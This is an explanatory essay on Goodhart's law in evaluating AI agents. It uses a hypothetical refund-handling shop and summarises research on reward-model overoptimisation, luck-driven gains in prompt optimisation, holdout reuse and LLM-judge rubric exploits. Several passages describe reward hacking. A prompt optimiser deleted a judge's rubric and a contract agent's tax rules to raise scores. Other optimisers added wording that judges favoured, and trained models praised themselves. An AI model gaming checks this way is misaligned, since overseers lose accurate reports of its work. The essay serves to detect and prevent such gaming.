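In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a later, better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

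In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation against a metric continues. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised answers against the smaller models. The large model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first and later fell.

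One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one that the imitation rated highest. The true gain then followed a simple curve:

true gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the originals, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models gave better true scores overall. So optimising an imperfect metric can help a good deal if the team stops in time or improves the metric.

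If random error is the metric's only flaw, there is no such peak. When true quality and error are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, Gao and colleagues show that the goal keeps rising with the metric, though by less:

expected true gain = measured gain × (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

If versions of the refund agent differ in true quality about as much as their scores vary by luck, about half of a measured 10-point gain is real.

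Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, prove a similar result for normal errors that are related to the goal, as long as quality varies more than error does. The bell shape matters because the outcome can be very different when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. The highest scores then come mostly from huge errors, and in one example they construct, pushing the metric ever higher drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws the same contrast in a simpler model.

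A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so these limits don't apply literally to the refund shop. But they suggest that when a team optimises its metric, the judge's average accuracy matters less than whether some trick always passes.

A false gain can come from luck, a flaw in a grader, or a blind spot shared by everyone and everything involved in the test. Adding test cases reduces only the risk from luck.

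### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose the shop tests 20 versions of its agent on 50 cases, and every version has a true pass rate of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 82% on average. Each score has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the highest of 20 values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

70 + 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 82

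In practice, the versions' scores are correlated because they are tested on the same cases. If the correlation is 0.5, the highest score averages about 79%. With 500 cases and independent errors, it averages 74%.

A team can estimate how large a gain to expect from luck alone. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt for detecting toxic comments. The comments mentioned eight identity groups, and they scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. The best prompt gained 1.9 percentage points, but if all 36 had been no better than the original, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 on average. To calculate that figure, they drew thousands of random samples from the test cases. In each sample, they subtracted every prompt's original gain from its new gain and recorded the largest difference.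 The shop could do this with stored results, without running its agent again.

Some gains that aren't due to luck still disappear when the language model changes. Across their three datasets, Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved accuracy on the group that had originally fared worst. None of the four gains held up on either of two other language models. If the shop replaces the model inside its agent, it may also have to repeat the optimisation.

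The bias can build up when a loop reuses the same cases. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions for about 20 rounds. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. When the loop scored rewrites on 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting with 16 items, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy hardly changed.

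They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, when it chose between prompts using 16 items:

| Task | Starting prompt | Gain on the 16 items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort questions by type | Basic | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sort bank customers' requests | Basic | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | Basic | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Sort questions by type | Already optimised | 25.0 | 1.6 |
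| Sort bank customers' requests | Already optimised | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The first row shows that optimisation can be well worth doing. But once a prompt is good, few changes improve it, and choosing the version with the highest score mostly selects for luck.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting each rewrite, such as a significance test, but none produced better final results than accepting any rewrite with a higher score. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used was more useful. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Their tasks were short questions rather than work for agents. Agents behave less predictably, which would probably make the bias larger.

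### How often a team can use a held-out set

If the shop tests all 20 versions on its held-out tasks and launches the one with the highest score, it is using those tasks to choose a version, so that score will tend to be inflated by luck too. The same thing happens more slowly if a developer repeatedly checks the held-out score and changes the agent in response.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing a held-out set safely. It compares a result on the development data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. Each reply reveals very little about the held-out set, so a team can make many comparisons, but only a limited number in which the two results differ.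 Both limits depend on the size of the held-out set, and the shop has too few tasks to gain much from the algorithm.

The reasoning behind another of their results is useful even for a small team. Suppose the shop learns only whether each version met the threshold, and a version that isn't good enough has a 0.1% chance of meeting it by luck. Five yes-or-no answers can come back in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so a developer who reacts to each one can arrive at no more than 32 different sixth versions. The chance that the sixth version passes by luck is therefore at most 32 × 0.1%, or 3.2%. If the developer had seen exact scores or read the failed transcripts, there would have been far more possible versions, and the limit would be too high to be useful.

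The shop should therefore use its held-out tasks only for launch decisions, reveal only whether the version passed, and log every use. After a few uses, it can move the tasks into the development suite and write new held-out tasks.

### Flaws that more cases don't fix

A held-out set gives little protection against a flawed grader, because the same grader marks both sets. If apologies earn undeserved credit on development tasks, they will also earn it on held-out ones.

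In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong LLM judge to score the answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, also scored the answers. With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off.

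At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits early in training and 65% near the end. For the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to credit an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. The refund shop should split its second criterion, which is prone to this error because it combines the identity check with approval for large refunds.

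Even a strong judge can't make up for a requirement missing from the rubric it scores against. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and relied on models for the final comparison, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The shop can still check that its criteria cover what the agent mustn't do, such as promise a date that the bank can't meet.

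*CARE* (2026) makes the same distinction between loopholes in a rubric and behaviour the rubric fails to cover, and proposes updating rubrics during training as new exploits appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another approach, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model never optimises the same rubric twice, but its own method repairs the rubric before training starts.

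### A field study of optimisation loops

These problems also occur when a team optimises only the wording of prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt-optimisation loops in production, mostly for reviewing contracts and legal compliance. One loop tried to bring an LLM judge's ratings of code quality, from 1 to 5, closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned text with no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. Because most of the reference ratings were nearer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop selected this version, and only a human audit caught the missing rubric.

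Wahi reports several other misleading scores:

- An agent passed 100% of 47 contract tasks, but only 68.1% in a sealed environment. Five other suites also reported 100%, when the true figures ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.
- A data error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent's correct warning counted as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its instructions.
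- The score for an agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the optimiser added wording that the judge favoured. The agent had become no better at finding violations.
- A judge tuned on 15 codebases matched the reference ratings 80% of the time. Across all 54 codebases, it matched 51.9%.

A held-out set would probably reveal only the last of these problems reliably. Rating everything 3, for example, might look just as good on new codebases.

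The study has a single author, and all its models came from one family. Its suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most had fewer than 20, and each pass rate came from one run. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model calibrated to their ratings rated the other 39. This may explain part of the fall in the judge's agreement from 80% to 51.9%. The judge was probably tuned on the 15 codebases that engineers rated. If so, it matched 12 of those ratings but only 16 of the model's 39. The study shows that these failures can happen, but it is too limited to estimate how often.

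### Fixed checks, frozen cases and planted cases

Wahi's response was PROCTOR, a system that divides the work of optimisation. One language model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. None of the models can apply the change. Code first checks that the prompt still works, that the required output format is unchanged, and that the draft doesn't add too much. The reviewer can't overrule these checks. If the draft passes both the checks and the review, the system applies it, reruns the suite and undoes the change if the score falls.

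Wahi counted 13 occasions in about 50 rounds when a safeguard stopped or undid a change. In six of them, the fixed checks and the reviewer had both accepted the change, but rerunning the suite showed that it lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the suite therefore caught more changes than any other safeguard, but it can't detect a change that raises the score for a bad reason.

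The count of 13 is also too favourable, because it includes the deleted rubric, which Wahi says the loop had accepted before a person noticed. Two more rejections happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the checks did. Nobody counted the bad changes that got through or ran the same loop without the safeguards.

Letting fixed checks overrule a judge makes sense when the rule is simple and correct. The refund shop could reject any new instructions that remove the identity check, whatever the score. But fixed checks catch only the problems somebody thought to list, and they can be wrong. One check in Wahi's suites failed correct quotations because the agent had left out standard wording.

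PROCTOR freezes its held-out cases at the start and never shows them to the models that propose changes. It reveals only the overall pass rate. In the largest suite, the score rose by 11.1 points on the development cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a real improvement, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so they could reveal only a large drop in the score.

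One safeguard is to plant cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a contract task that mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. The runs that scored 100% had "passed" it. The refund shop could write a task in which the answer key expects a refund of $71.38 for a $64 kettle. An agent that works from the order would never pay that amount, so a pass means that something is wrong with the test, even if it's a problem the shop hadn't anticipated. This complements fake agents, such as one that does nothing, which reveal tasks that are too easy to pass.

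A planted case won't catch an agent that flatters the judge, and an agent could in principle fail it on purpose. Its label is also deliberately wrong, so the shop should leave it out of the score and hide its result from the optimiser. Otherwise the optimiser might change good instructions to satisfy it, as Wahi's optimiser did with the tax rules.

Wahi acknowledges other weaknesses in PROCTOR. The reviewer is itself an LLM judge, and the optimiser can revise a rejected draft up to three times after seeing the reviewer's objections, so the accepted version may be better or only more persuasive. Four rounds of rewording the code-quality judge's rubric lowered its agreement with the reference ratings from 46.3% to 42.6%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons before its score, but that was a gain of only five codebases.

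### When one source supplies the agent, the rubric and the judge

A metric derived from the refund agent's code can inherit a developer's mistake, such as counting the 30 days from the order date. The same can happen if that developer writes the agent's instructions, the criteria and the judge's prompt. The judge then approves the agent's wrong refusals, so the score is high. Held-out tasks written by the same developer won't reveal the mistake. Using one model family for both the agent and the judge can have a similar effect, because both may misread the same clause. The judge may also favour its own family's style.

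The remedy is to check the metric against independent evidence. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tuned a judge's rubric on trials whose true outcomes they knew, then froze it and applied it to new trials. On τ-bench, the tuned rubric had a false-pass rate of 0.115, compared with 0.173 for a generic rubric. The approach is promising, but the whole difference comes from three trials. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one about a quarter of the time. Quinn and colleagues also used a single small model as both agent and judge, so the judge was not independent of the agent it evaluated.

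The refund shop can have its finance staff write some of the tasks from the policy, without seeing the agent's instructions. People who didn't help build the agent can supply the reference labels, and a judge model from another company can grade the launch test. Using a different judge model reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that even their panel of judges from three companies may share weaknesses with the judges it was checking. Refunds that finance later reverses are better evidence than a judge's grades.

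### Measures that nobody optimises

A team needs at least one measure that it watches but never uses to choose between versions. The shop could track reversed refunds, customers who write again within a week, and human verdicts on a random sample of conversations. If the main score rises for three months and none of these improves, the shop should suspect that the score is rising without the agent getting better.

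The second measure must have different weaknesses from the main one. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. A team using Arena-Hard as its second measure would have missed the harm to instruction following.

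Once a developer starts choosing versions by the number of repeat contacts, that number becomes another target. Vetoing a launch because of it also selects versions by that number, though more weakly. An occasional veto does little harm, but a team that vetoes every other version needs a new second measure.

### Fresh labels on a schedule

Optimisation can also make a judge less accurate without changing the judge at all. Here is what might happen to the shop's results on 200 trials after a month of optimisation:

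| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good trials, all passed by the judge | 160 | 184 |
| Bad trials that the judge fails | 36 | 6 |
| Bad trials that the judge passes | 4 | 10 |
| **Judge's score** | 82% | 97% |
| **True pass rate** | 80% | 92% |
| **Share of bad trials that the judge catches** | 90% | 38% |

The agent did improve by 12 points. But the optimiser mostly removed failures the judge could detect, so the judge misses most of those that remain. If the shop still relied on its old labels, it would believe its judge catches 90% of failures.

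The shop should therefore label a fresh random sample before each launch and on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly. Anthropic suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week. When someone edits the judge's rubric, the shop should recheck the judge on labelled requests that include kinds the last check left out. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such edits can leave a judge agreeing with the reference labels on a validation set but change its verdicts on requests outside that set.

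### When to retire a metric

A metric that nearly every version passes can no longer show improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its existing tests used short, one-step coding problems, and the model's gains were on longer work. Qodo then built a new evaluation that showed those gains. Old tasks can still be useful as a *regression suite*, which a team runs after every change to check that the agent can still do what it did before. The refund shop might keep the kettle task in its suite long after every version passes it.

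Several other signs suggest that a metric should stop guiding development:

- The score keeps rising while the measures that nobody optimises stay flat.
- Human labellers reject a growing share of the trials that have newly begun to pass.
- The policy or the mix of customers' requests has changed, and the tasks have not.
- Nobody would make a different decision if the score were five points lower.

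Somebody has to be responsible for noticing these signs. Anthropic found it worked best for a dedicated team to own the shared evaluation software while experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks.

When the shop replaces a metric, it should regrade stored transcripts, as it would after changing a criterion, but they may not show how the agent will behave under the new rules. Suppose the shop raises the limit for unapproved refunds from $100 to $250. Regrading the transcripts can show how many old failures the new rule would excuse, but not how well the agent handles a $200 refund on its own, because under the old rule an employee had to approve every one.
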